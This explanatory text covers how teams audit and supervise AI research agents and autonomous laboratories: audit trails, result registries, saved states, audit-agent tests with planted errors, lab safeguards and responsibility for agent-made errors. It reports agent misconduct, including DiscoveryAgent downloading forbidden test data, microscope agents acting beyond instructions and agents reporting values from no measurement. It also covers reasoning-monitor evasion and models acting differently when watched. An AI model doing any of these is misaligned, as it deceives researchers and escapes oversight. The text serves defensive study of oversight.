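Some laboratories have had to keep audit trails for decades. The main American rule, 21 CFR Part 11, took effect in 1997 and applies to electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires, such as those from a safety study of a new drug. It does not normally cover a university project on neural networks, but it is a useful model for any team.

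Part 11 requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that records the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must leave the earlier entry readable, and the laboratory must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself. Each electronic signature must belong to one individual, and the signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The laboratory must also validate its software and limit access to authorized people.

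The FDA's separate rules for laboratory safety studies also require anyone who changes an automated entry to give a reason. In 2003, the agency announced it would use discretion in enforcing some Part 11 requirements, including the one for audit trails, but laboratories must still follow the underlying rules for their studies.

This system assumes that people operate the computers, so research agents fit it poorly. If an agent works through a scientist's account, the audit trail will attribute the agent's changes to the scientist. The agent therefore needs its own account, and a person has to provide any signature. Part 11 does not mention prompts, model replies or abandoned analyses, so a laboratory could comply with it and still be unable to find out why an agent excluded a sample.

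### A registry of measured values

Software can also use the record to stop an error before publication. AutoResearchClaw keeps a registry of every value its experiments produce, including the result for each random seed and the mean and standard deviation for each condition. Before drafting, Liu and colleagues have software fill the results tables directly from the registry, so the language model doesn't have to copy the numbers. After drafting, another program extracts every number from the text and looks for it among the values recorded for the same condition.

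If a number in the abstract, experiments or results section has no match, the system rejects the paper. In other sections, it replaces the number with a visible placeholder. The writing agent can read the registry but not change it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most misplaced numbers appear somewhere in an agent's files, so it is important to match numbers within a condition.

Liu and colleagues kept the best of three unguided runs on each of ten topics. Three papers reached the acceptance mark with verification and five without it, but a manual check found that three of the five unverified papers contained values that appeared in no measurement record.

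Three of the papers accepted with verification were free of unrecorded values, compared with two of those accepted without it. These figures therefore don't support Liu and colleagues' description of the lower acceptance rate as a tradeoff for scientific integrity. Ten topics are too few to tell whether verification also improves papers without unrecorded values.

The registry can show only that an experiment produced a number, which is why the rows of zeros in the cross-validation study passed. Scores doubled by a programming error would also pass, as would the best of 20 runs presented as the only one. Claims without numbers, such as the claim that a method is robust, are not checked at all.

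The values in the registry must also come from real measurements. An agent could write an invented value into its code, which the program would then report as a result. To prevent this, AutoResearchClaw scans the code for such values before running it and accepts results only through a measurement module that the agent's code can't alter. By default, it also disconnects the network while experiments run, so the code can't download ready-made results.

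### DiscoveryAgent's saved states

The registry covers only numbers. DiscoveryAgent, which researchers at Stanford University and other institutions presented in November 2026, keeps the history of a whole project so that an auditor can question any part of it.

In each round, the directing agent sends a series of queries to specialised agents, for example asking one to write and run code. After every query, the software saves the directing agent's conversation, the interim results, the report so far and the configuration. For each round, it also saves the starting configuration and the report before and after the system added it to the project's notes. If a scientist chose the hypothesis, the software saves the alternatives too. These saved states form a tree that an auditor can search by round and then by query.

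The code, data and figures go into Git, a program that stores successive versions of files. Each version is labeled with the round and query that produced it, so an auditor can see what information the agents had and which files were on the disk at a given moment.

Git calculates an identifier for each version from its contents and its history, so changing an old version changes every identifier after it. Someone with full control of the repository could still rewrite the whole history. A careful team would keep a copy of the latest identifier somewhere else, so that a mismatch would reveal the change.

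Some of the record consists of summaries that the agents wrote. The coding agent sends back a short summary of its work, and the directing agent relies on it. An auditor should check these summaries against the code and output, as with any other claim.

DiscoveryAgent's audit agents have two configurations. In the read-only one, an audit agent can search and read files and run shell commands, but it has no tools for editing files or fetching web pages. In the other, it can also write and run new analyses in a separate folder, while the original files stay locked. Shell commands can often change files, so a team that copies the read-only configuration should lock the files there as well.

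New analyses are useful when a report matches the record but the science is weak. In the immune-cell project, DiscoveryAgent reported that "relay genes", which many genes regulate and which influence many others, were especially likely to be promising drug targets. An audit agent repeated the analysis, adjusting for how thoroughly databases describe each gene, because well-studied genes accumulate more labels of every kind. After the adjustment, only the link with small-molecule drugs held up. Comparing the report with the record could not have revealed the problem, because the original analysis had not included this adjustment.

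### Testing whether auditors find false claims

To test the audit agents, DiscoveryAgent's developers took 50 claims from its report on the variable stars and falsified 25 of them. Some changes inflated a result or a sample size. Others removed a caveat, misdescribed the method or described a validation that had never happened. The developers made the changes with Anthropic's Claude models and ran the auditor on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, so that the same company's models did not both insert the errors and look for them. The auditor labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The developers repeated the test with five different selections of false claims.

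They scored the auditor with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the flagged claims that really are false, and recall is the share of the false claims that the auditor flags:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. An auditor that flags 24 of the 25 false claims and one sound claim has a precision and recall of 0.96, so its F1 is also 0.96.

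The auditor's mean F1 was 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, since recall would be perfect and precision one half. An auditor with only the report must therefore have labelled most of the false claims as supported or uncertain. Answering "uncertain" is sensible when there is nothing to check a claim against, but the error still goes undetected.

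The developers ran the same test on reports from Kosmos and a simple coding agent, using the records those systems had left. Kosmos left 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and files, while the coding agent left one large, unstructured folder. The auditor did worse with both than with DiscoveryAgent's record. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, did nearly as well as Sol with DiscoveryAgent's record but fell further behind Sol with the other two records.

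In the cases the developers describe, the evidence existed but was hard to find or interpret. One claim about Kosmos's classifier was altered so that the reported rate at which it confused two rare types of star was 34% instead of 43%. Four of nine auditors missed the change because the correct value was in a notebook's output rather than the main results table. In the coding agent's folder, several summaries mixed scores from different versions of the model, so two of nine audits missed an inflated score.

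The comparison favours DiscoveryAgent somewhat, because its developers designed both the record and the test. The three reports also contained different claims, so some of the planted errors may have been easier to find. AI graders rated the difficulty without knowing which system each claim came from, and DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained after the developers adjusted for these ratings.

The score would also be lower for a report with few errors. Suppose an auditor catches 96% of false claims and wrongly flags 4% of sound ones. If only two of 50 claims are false, it will usually catch both, but it will also flag about two of the 48 sound ones, so about half of its warnings will be wrong. That is still manageable for a person, who has to check about four claims instead of 50.

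A more basic limit is that every planted error made the report disagree with the record. The test therefore does not cover cases where an agent chooses the wrong method, carries it out and describes it accurately, because the report and the record then agree. For this reason, the developers say the test measures how well errors in research records are found, not scientific correctness.

### Eight reviewers and 36 planted errors

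The developers also tested whether an audit agent helps people. They used AI to write a paper from an unfinished project on ProteinGym, a benchmark of protein mutations, and planted 36 errors in it. Language models had proposed 75 errors, and the developers removed the easy ones, the duplicates and those that nobody was likely to find in the time available.

Eight machine-learning researchers then each had an hour to review the paper. Four received the paper and the code, and the other four also received the saved states and an audit agent that could search them.

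| | Paper and code | With saved states and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but the four people without an audit agent found only one planted error between them, so one more would have halved the headline figure of 14 times as many errors. Even the reviewers with an audit agent each found only about a tenth of the planted errors. Reported problems that matched no planted error were not necessarily false alarms, since the paper may also have contained unplanted errors.

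The study also can't separate the value of the record from the value of an AI assistant, because the developers barred the other four reviewers from using AI tools. Another group with the paper, the code and an ordinary coding assistant would have shown how much the saved states added. A scientist without DiscoveryAgent would probably use such an assistant.

The audit agent is itself a language model and can also be wrong. In one session it flagged a statistical inconsistency, but when the reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper, it recognised that it had confused two quantities and withdrew the finding. A reviewer who had copied the agent's findings without checking them would have reported an error that did not exist. An audit agent could also withdraw a correct finding when a confident reviewer objects. Reviewers should therefore ask it for the file and line behind each finding and look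 at them.

### Undoing a forbidden download

The audit agents also found a serious problem that nobody had planted. During an autonomous run on ProteinGym, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data, which was forbidden. It had been using stored predictions of how mutations affect proteins, and an audit agent traced these predictions back to the download and identified the round in which it happened.

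The developers went back to the state saved at the end of round 5, because the notes, the code and the choice of later hypotheses could all have depended on the downloaded file, and deleting it would not have undone that. They blocked the web addresses known to hold the benchmark's results, isolated the system's files more strictly and resumed the project from round 6. Audits of the later rounds, and of the separate run that a scientist had steered, found no further access to the test data.

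The saved states let the developers keep five rounds of work. Without a record of when the download happened, they would have had to discard the whole run or guess which parts were still sound.

The repair was incomplete because a list of blocked addresses covers only the known copies of the data. *DiscoveryAgent* describes its other barriers as a way to reduce accidental access. Disconnecting the network during experiments, as AutoResearchClaw does, blocks more routes to the data. It would also prevent an agent from looking up something it legitimately needs, so a team has to supply the data and software beforehand.

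### What records cannot show

A log is better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and an audit trail can store it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to do it may be fragile.

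An agent's written reasoning may not reflect why it made a choice. For example, it might choose a cutoff because it makes the result significant, then write that it was following common practice. An auditor who reads only the explanation would find nothing wrong, but one who also reads the log of discarded attempts might see that the agent tried five other cutoffs first.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning, which makes it harder for them to keep something out of the text. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had studied how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control what they write. It was less optimistic, concluding that models will become harder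 to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, although it called both measures imperfect.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, reported similar results in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some details in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. These tests used explicit instructions, and the Institute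 gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

An agent's written reasoning can still help an auditor find the right file, and an admission that the agent is taking a shortcut saves the auditor some work. But the absence of an admission proves little, and the auditor should check any stated reason as they would any other claim. If an agent writes that it excluded three samples because an instrument failed, the auditor should look for the failure in the instrument's own log.

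The Institute also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored, which limits what a team can learn by testing its research agent. For example, a team might leave test answers within the agent's reach to see whether it uses them. An agent that recognises the test may ignore the answers, then use similar ones in a real project. Both logs would be accurate, but the test log would be a poor guide to the agent's normal behaviour. Records of ordinary work are better evidence, provided the team logs tests and ordinary work in the same way. Planting errors to test human reviewers doesn't have this weakness, although the reviewers may be more alert if they know about the test.

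An audit agent could also behave differently in a test than in routine use. DiscoveryAgent's auditors were explicitly told to find misrepresented claims, and half of the claims were false. An auditor that has seen only sound reports for weeks might search less thoroughly, so a team should occasionally plant a false claim in its routine audits as well.

Finally, a log covers only the channels that feed into it. If an agent can reach the internet through an unlogged channel, an audit that finds no forbidden download shows only that none passed through the logged ones. The finding is far more informative if the team routes all of the agent's network traffic through a single point that the agent can't bypass and logs everything there.

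## Supervising agents that run physical experiments

In computer-only research, a complete log lets an auditor repeat almost everything the agent did. A laboratory log contains the commands and the measurements, but it may not match what physically happened to the sample. For example, if the software tells a robot to add five microlitres of an enzyme and a bubble in the pipette means that only three reach the tube, the log will still show five.

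An unexpected reading can come from the sample, from equipment that has drifted out of adjustment, or from the measurement itself. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the conditions the software commanded, those the equipment produced, and those the instruments observed. Finding the source of an unexpected reading requires more tests, which take time and can use up or change the sample. Unlike a file, which an auditor can reread as often as necessary, a small tube of sample may allow only one more measurement.

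*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the faults that can ruin a sound biological experiment. If someone swaps two tubes at the start, every later step can run perfectly and the report will still describe the wrong samples. Missing data can also mislead. If mixtures that form a solid tend to clog the needle, most of the missing results will be from those mixtures, and the remaining results will misrepresent the whole set.

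A team can keep part of each sample in storage, which allows someone to repeat a measurement, but not to undo a reaction.

Some work is also dangerous when it is done correctly. If a robot follows its protocol and makes a toxin, a check for faulty execution will find nothing wrong. *Safe-SDL* (2026) adds that traditional laboratory safety assumes someone is present who can judge the situation and intervene, which may not be true of a robot laboratory at night.

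### What AutoDNA does by itself

AutoDNA is an autonomous laboratory for experiments with DNA and RNA at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, reports that its makers published the work in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. A user types a request in ordinary language, and a group of language-model agents plans the experiment and runs it on more than 20 kinds of instrument.

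*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account by the same team, describes how the agents divide the work. One agent searches the literature, another checks which reagents are in stock, and a planning agent writes the procedure. A programming agent turns the procedure into instrument code, and a hardware agent schedules and runs it. If the results are disappointing, another agent suggests reasons and the planner revises the procedure. In one project, the agents tried different washing solutions, added a surfactant and raised the enzyme concentration to improve a method of building DNA strands.

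The system describes every instrument as a few basic commands with plain-language explanations, so the programming agent doesn't have to deal with each machine's low-level controls. For example, a thermal cycler, which heats and cools small tubes, has one command to set the temperature and another to start.

Before the instruments move, AutoDNA runs the code in a simulation of the laboratory. The simulation tracks liquid volumes and checks instrument settings and container positions, according to 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a Chinese news report. In one experiment, the simulation caught code that would have measured a sample's fluorescence before the container was in the instrument.

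The longest demonstration stored a digital message in 78 strands of DNA and read it back correctly. It took about 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware operations, or one every 64 seconds on average. According to 网易科技, people mainly cleared waste and refilled reagents and supplies when the system prompted them.

*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026), a blog post about the *Nature* paper, gives a fuller list of what people did. They built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The equipment failures are unsurprising in a run this long. If each operation had a one in 10,000 chance of failing, a run of 11,382 operations would have a 68% chance of at least one failure.

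### The disagreement over oversight

In Heidi Ledford's news story in *Nature*, which Turner quotes, the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objects: "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." He thinks it is important for a person to be in the loop.

People kept AutoDNA running by refilling its reagents, but this was not oversight, just as the manual chores in Eve's laboratory were not. Lucks argues that nobody was following the work closely enough to stop it for a good reason.

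Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's makers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan with additional guardrails, including explicit human authorization and the ability to monitor and pause experiments in progress. This is a substantial concession, because Chen is describing safeguards the laboratory would need rather than those that protected the published experiments.

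James Zou, a Stanford researcher who wrote a commentary for the same journal, distinguishes operational safety, which means that the equipment runs the experiment without accidents or damage, from biosecurity, which means preventing people from using biology to cause harm. AutoDNA's simulation contributes to operational safety because it can detect a missing container, but it was not built to assess whether anyone should do the experiment. Zou wants laboratories to screen proposed experiments before running them, especially as more people gain access.

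The published demonstrations involved only nucleic acids, not cells or animals, and Turner notes that they do not show that a novice could use the system for dangerous biology. Lucks's objection is therefore weaker against these experiments than against the service AutoDNA's makers hope to build, in which non-specialists could order experiments. Someone could then make an unsafe request without the expertise it would once have required, and without colleagues who might have asked about it.

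### Seven safeguards, in the order an experiment meets them

No single check covers both operational safety and biosecurity, so a laboratory needs several.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Control over who may use the system | Unknown or untrained users | Mistakes by approved users |
| Screening of the proposed work | Aims and materials known to be dangerous | Hazards that nobody has recognised |
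| Limits on instruments and materials | Any action outside the allowed range | Bad choices within the range |
| Simulation | Missing steps, wrong order, impossible volumes | Anything the simulation does not model |
| Human authorization for listed classes of work | Risks that depend on judgement | Classes missing from the list, and careless approval |
| Monitoring with a stop control | Faults that sensors detect in time | Silent faults and very fast ones |
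| A record of who authorized what | The source of a problem, afterwards | Everything, while the run is in progress |

### Access and screening

Laboratories that sell experiments to outside customers already have some control over who uses them. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how scientists can submit an experiment to Ginkgo Bioworks online, see a cost estimate and have robots run it. But the post *no there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* quotes Tessa Alexanian, who compares getting started to establishing a client relationship rather than opening an account.

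That relationship gives the staff a chance to find out who the customer is and what they want. But it arises because these laboratories are hard to use, and would weaken as ordering became easier. A laboratory that expects many outside users should replace it with deliberate checks of identity, training and institutional supervision. Tang and colleagues propose one version of this, licensing users. When an agent submits the request, the checks should apply to the person responsible for it.

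Screening then applies to the experiment instead of the user, because a qualified biologist can ask for something hazardous without realising it and a newcomer can ask for something harmless. Turner recommends that evaluators test the whole system, including whether its screening finds and correctly classifies risky or prohibited experiments. Testing only a model's answers to questions would leave out the part that matters, which is the agents' ability to operate the equipment.

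AutoDNA's agents revise the procedure after each round of results, so the final experiment may differ from the one the user requested. Screening only the original request would miss those changes. A sensible rule would let the agent vary concentrations and times within an approved range, but require it to submit any new material or aim for screening.

### Limits that do not depend on the agent

An early test on a real instrument showed why laboratories should enforce limits outside the agent. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave language models control of a microscope that maps a surface by moving a fine tip across it. A careless movement can damage the tip or the sample. Each model attempted each of the benchmark's 100 tasks three times.

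GPT-4o, the best of the four models, succeeded on all three attempts in 65% of the tasks. It failed to follow its instructions in 5.7% of all attempts. In one case, it was told to change only the cantilever, the tiny arm that carries the tip, but also made potentially risky tip movements. In another, it was told only to capture an image and calculate the friction, but did more. Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and suggest that the models may have acted from memory instead of following the request.

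These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the design of the safeguards is still instructive. Mandal and colleagues divided the microscope's functions into general operations and critical ones, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, where a small coding error could seriously damage the instrument. They withheld the documentation for critical operations from the agent and left that work to trained experts.

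This would not have prevented the risky tip movements, because controlling the tip counted as a general operation. Withholding documentation is also weaker than blocking a command, since a model may have learned the command during training. The team considered having a person review risky actions but left this out because waiting for people would slow the experiments.

A newer test suggests that models' ability to recognize danger is a poor substitute for fixed limits. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gave models 164 tasks set in scenes of laboratory benches, sinks and fume hoods, photographed by a robot's cameras. Models had to identify hazards and plan what to do, which in dangerous cases meant stopping, warning someone or refusing. GPT-5.2 answered 76.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but scored only 53.7% when it had to identify the hazards and write the plan itself.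 People scored 92.0% and 87.3%. No robot carried out the plans, and there are now newer models than those tested in March, so the results don't show how often a current agent would cause an accident. But the gap between GPT-5.2's two scores is a reason not to approve an agent just because it did well on a multiple-choice safety test.

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, set firmer limits on an agent at a Toronto laboratory. The experiment tested six oxidants, each in four amounts, for making an organic dye. These tests and four controls filled 28 wells on a plastic plate. The agent chose which well to measure next with an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its parts by their mass.

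A researcher approved the goal, the measurement method, the volume and number of injections, and the list of wells. The researcher also had to switch on the agent's permission to act, and could stop the agent at any time. Ordinary software then checked every request, and the agent could not bypass these checks. The software automatically rejected requests 12 times in the first 52 minutes, including once when the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had switched on its permission.

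After that, the agent could work for long periods alone. During the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. It also noticed that two wells had probably never received their samples. A completely failed transfer is relatively easy to spot, but a well that received two-thirds of the intended dose could look like a real, weaker reaction.

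The weak point was a person's change to the limits. About 20 minutes after approving the work, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved limit, so the change went directly into the stored record and bypassed the approval procedure. This did no harm, and the approved part of the work used exactly 20 injections. But people will edit the record if that is the only way to make a reasonable change. An amendment form with a name, a reason and the old value would have taken little effort to build.

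These limits on the instrument could stop an unapproved measurement method or an extra injection, but chemists had to judge whether the reactions made sense. Limits on materials are even simpler. A laboratory that doesn't stock a dangerous chemical, or keeps it in a cabinet the robots can't open, doesn't have to rely on the agent to avoid using it.

### What a simulation leaves out

A simulation can test code that has already passed the limits without using up materials if the attempt fails. The mistakes it catches are common enough to matter. In their earlier work, Wu and colleagues found that the programming agent had left out a transfer of reagents, so the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells. The agent found and corrected the omission using the instrument descriptions. A simulation that tracks liquid volumes could catch such an omission if the agent missed it.

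But the simulation relies on the software's record of how the laboratory is set up. If a technician has put the wrong bottle in position three, the simulation won't show that the real robot will draw the wrong liquid. Barcodes on the bottles help catch this mistake, but they can't show that a reagent has gone off.

The main error in AutoDNA's DNA synthesis probably came from such a physical effect. Some strands were missing a letter, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the magnetic beads holding the DNA clumped together. Tracking volumes and positions would not reveal clumping. The team found the errors by reading the finished DNA, so measuring the product was the more useful check in this case.

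Approval based on a simulation can also become outdated. When AutoDNA finds that a heater is in use, it can rewrite the code to use a thermal cycler instead. This saves time, but the new code needs its own simulation. If a person approved the experiment because of a feature of the original instrument, that person needs to approve the changed experiment too.

### Authorization for classes of work

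Human authorization is more practical when it covers a whole experiment or a class of work, because no one could usefully approve 11,382 separate operations. At ten seconds each, the approvals would take almost 32 hours, and the testers in Anthropic's study of its coding agent were refusing very few dangerous commands after only 50 requests.

A laboratory might require human approval before experiments with pathogens and toxins, explosive or highly poisonous chemicals, samples from patients, and any material or temperature it hasn't used before. The last category is important because a list of known dangers can't include unexpected ones. Letting work that fits a validated template start at once, as Tang and colleagues suggest, would also address most of Mandal and colleagues' worry about delays.

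The person asked to let an experiment continue should see its aim, the materials and quantities, the expected products, the screening and simulation results, and a plan for what happens if the run stops halfway. They also need the relevant expertise, because a programmer can confirm that the code is sound without knowing that two of the chemicals must never be mixed.

### Watching a run and stopping it

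Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, run an autonomous laboratory, the A-Lab, which makes and tests new materials around the clock. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, work stops and a graduate student gets an email and a message. The student can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem, according to Scientific American.

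This works well for a jammed rack, which can wait until someone wakes up. A toxic gas leak needs an immediate response, so the laboratory also needs automatic sensors and switches that work independently of the agent. Neither arrangement detects slow drift in a balance, because the drift doesn't stop the equipment or trigger a safety sensor. To detect drift, a team can include samples with known values in every batch and stop the run if their results fall outside a set range.

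Stopping an experiment can also be dangerous. If a reaction gives off heat, cutting power to the whole machine may switch off the cooling too. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes software that monitors timing, measurement quality and safety margins throughout a run, and follows a predefined shutdown procedure when one of them fails. The proposal still needs testing on real equipment. Meanwhile, a laboratory can write such a procedure for each hazardous process and rehearse it with harmless materials.

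The last safeguard is a record of who authorized what. It helps investigators find other experiments with the same fault after an accident, though it can't prevent an accident during the run. Besides the items in an ordinary audit trail, it should contain the identity and batch number of each material, the latest calibration of each instrument, and every change to a limit. It must also distinguish approvals by people from actions by software, as electronic records in regulated laboratories must.

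### The A-Lab's new materials

The conclusion can be wrong even when all seven safeguards work. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and the system identified the products by X-ray diffraction, in which the pattern of scattered X-rays depends on how the atoms are arranged.

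Other researchers questioned whether the X-ray patterns identified the compounds clearly and whether the compounds were new. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later reanalysed the patterns by hand and reported the results in *Author Correction*. They removed one compound because it had been included in the system's training data by mistake. Of the 40 remaining successes, they confirmed 36 and found the other four inconclusive. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction system, not necessarily new to science, and the original paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials".

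The system was therefore right about what it had made in at least 90% of these cases, a respectable result for robots working around the clock. The claim of novelty was the larger problem. Fixing it would have required a thorough literature search and a clear definition of "novel", not better robots.

The A-Lab's speed made both checks harder to keep up with, since it reported a success about every ten hours. A specialist who spent half a working day on each of the 41 compounds, checking the X-ray analysis and searching for earlier reports, would have needed about 20 working days, longer than the experiments took. That is still a small burden compared with announcing a discovery and having to correct it.

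*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) describes a later project that ran into the same difficulties as the A-Lab. The project made seven of 16 target compounds, but its own researchers reported that six of the seven were already known. Searching the main database of inorganic crystal structures isn't enough to show that a compound is new, because a compound missing from it may still appear in the literature. Disordered crystals, in which different elements share the same positions in a random arrangement, cause further trouble. To judge from powder diffraction whether a crystal is ordered or disordered, an analyst has to fit both models. A program that tries only the ordered model could mistake a known disordered compound for the predicted new one.

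People could correct the A-Lab's errors by reanalysing the saved X-ray patterns, without repeating the 17 days of experiments. If the fault had been in the powders, the saved data would not have been enough.

### More experiments, more accidents

A faster laboratory also has more opportunities for accidents. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that policymakers have concentrated on people who might use AI to make biological weapons and paid too little attention to accidents. Managing accidents and other unintended harm is called biosafety, as distinct from biosecurity.

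GovAI gives three reasons. Laboratory accidents are a persistent and well-documented source of harm in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. AI makes people more able to do advanced biological work and increases the number who attempt it. It may also spread that work to hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but lack safety staff or procedures.

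If AI increases the number of experiments tenfold and the accident rate per experiment stays the same, there will be ten times as many accidents, even if no single experiment becomes more dangerous. Automation could lower the rate by keeping people away from hazardous samples and repeating routine steps more consistently, but it would have to lower it by 90% to keep the total number of accidents from rising.

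Measures against accidents and misuse partly overlap. Tracking dangerous materials makes them harder to lose or steal, and safety training can reveal unauthorized work. GovAI does not present biosafety as a replacement for defences against deliberate attacks, which may be rarer than accidents but much more severe. A laboratory with excellent containment could still produce something dangerous for a customer who intends to misuse it.

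GovAI's four priorities would apply at different points:

- AI developers would require evidence of biosafety before giving users access to models with sufficiently dangerous biological abilities, and suppliers of other controlled tools would do the same.
- A central registry would collect accidents and near misses involving AI.
- Insurers, funders and investors would consider biosafety standards when deciding whom to support.
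- Autonomous laboratories would have standards for physical containment, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

The stop conditions are the most direct answer to Lucks, because they would bring a person back into an experiment when it became unusual. They would have to be specific to be useful. A simple sensor can trigger a stop "if the pressure in the cabinet rises above this value", but "stop if something looks unsafe" leaves the decision to the agent.

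The registry would help laboratories find hazards that none can reliably find alone. By the rule of three, 3,000 experiments without an accident show only that a laboratory's accident rate is probably below one in 1,000. If the laboratory then runs 100,000 experiments a year, it could still have almost 100 accidents a year. Near misses are more common than accidents, so reports from many laboratories could reveal a faulty valve or a confusing protocol before anyone gets hurt. The reports would have to include runs that a technician rescued, which laboratories that advertise their autonomy may be reluctant to disclose.

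## Who is responsible for the work, and what the rules require

A laboratory's authorization records can show who approved an experiment. Under minimal oversight, though, an agent may make a faulty decision without anyone's approval, so the records contain no person's name for that decision. Someone must still correct the paper, answer questions about it and deal with any harm.

### The responsibility gap

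Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, warn that heavy reliance on agents can create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is fully answerable for an error. Their essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, argues that a machine can't be accountable because it is not a moral agent, meaning a being that can have duties and deserve blame. But its users may have good excuses, such as poor training, not knowing the agent's limits, or a result too complicated for them to check. If everyone involved has such an excuse, no one bears full responsibility.

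The essay compares these researchers to drivers who have crashed a Tesla while using its driving assistance. It also suggests that the gap will widen, because research guidelines increasingly tell scientists to verify what AI produces, but scientists who have delegated a task for years may lose the skills to do so.

The usual reply is that whoever starts the agent or signs the paper is responsible. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) defend a version of this view in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, although two of them also wrote the earlier essay. They hold that a person is morally responsible for something if they helped to cause it, are a moral agent, and had a relevant duty. Their example is a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child can't be blamed, but the parent can, for failing in a duty to supervise the child. A scientist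 who starts an agent is in much the same position as the parent.

This reply deals with many of the excuses, because scientists usually choose the situation they are in. Nobody had to read the 14 million tokens behind Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm, since the company had a proof checker. A scientist who has no comparable test and can't follow the work can decline to publish it. If they put their name on it anyway, they can be held responsible for that choice, even if they could never have found the error.

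The reply is weaker when the fault lies in the agent's design. In The AI Scientist v2, the component that selects experiments could see the test scores, and a user would have learned this only by studying the code. The developers surely deserve much of the blame for any inflated result. Resnik and colleagues usefully compare agents to laboratory instruments. If a microscope turns out to be badly calibrated, the researcher has to correct the paper but hasn't cheated. The duty to correct an error can therefore always fall on the people who signed the paper, while blame depends on what each person knew and could have done.

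US federal rules allow an institution to find a scientist guilty of research misconduct for acting recklessly, even without intent. Resnik and colleagues argue that using AI to conduct research without reviewing its output would be reckless. They admit that charging a scientist over something an agent did would be unprecedented, and they want clearer guidance on how to distinguish recklessness from negligence.

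That guidance would have to define "output". Under minimal oversight a person reads the final paper, and if that counts as a review, the rule requires very little. If the output includes the code and logs, minimal oversight might be reckless. The second reading fits the evidence better, because Luo and colleagues' AI reviewer did little better than guessing when it was given only the paper.

### What a signature is worth

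Readers may take a signature as evidence that the work is sound, but they can't tell from it how well the signer checked the work. Suppose that 20% of an agent's papers contain a serious fault, and that the signer rejects any paper in which they find one. If the signer catches 60% of the faults, about 9% of the signed papers will be faulty. If the signer can't check the work and catches nothing, the figure stays at 20%.

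A signature from someone who could not have checked the work still has some value. Readers know whom to ask, and the signer's reputation is at risk, which may discourage them from signing such work again. But this deterrent depends on someone else finding errors in the work.

Hosseini and colleagues suggest that research teams appoint an "AI guarantor" or validation expert to take responsibility for the parts of a project that AI produced. People would then know whom to ask about those parts, but the work would improve only if the guarantor had time to examine the files and the power to stop publication. Otherwise the guarantor, quite possibly the team's most junior member, would just be the person blamed for errors.

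### Who can enforce oversight

Outside bodies can back up these duties with penalties, but most of them get involved late.

| Body | When it usually gets involved | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | Before a study with human participants | Refuse permission |
| Preprint server | When someone submits a paper | Reject the paper or suspend the author |
| Journal or conference | At submission, and after publication if someone complains | Reject or retract the paper |
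| University or other employer | After an allegation | Investigate and find misconduct |
| Government | When a law covers the system or its use | Impose duties and penalties |

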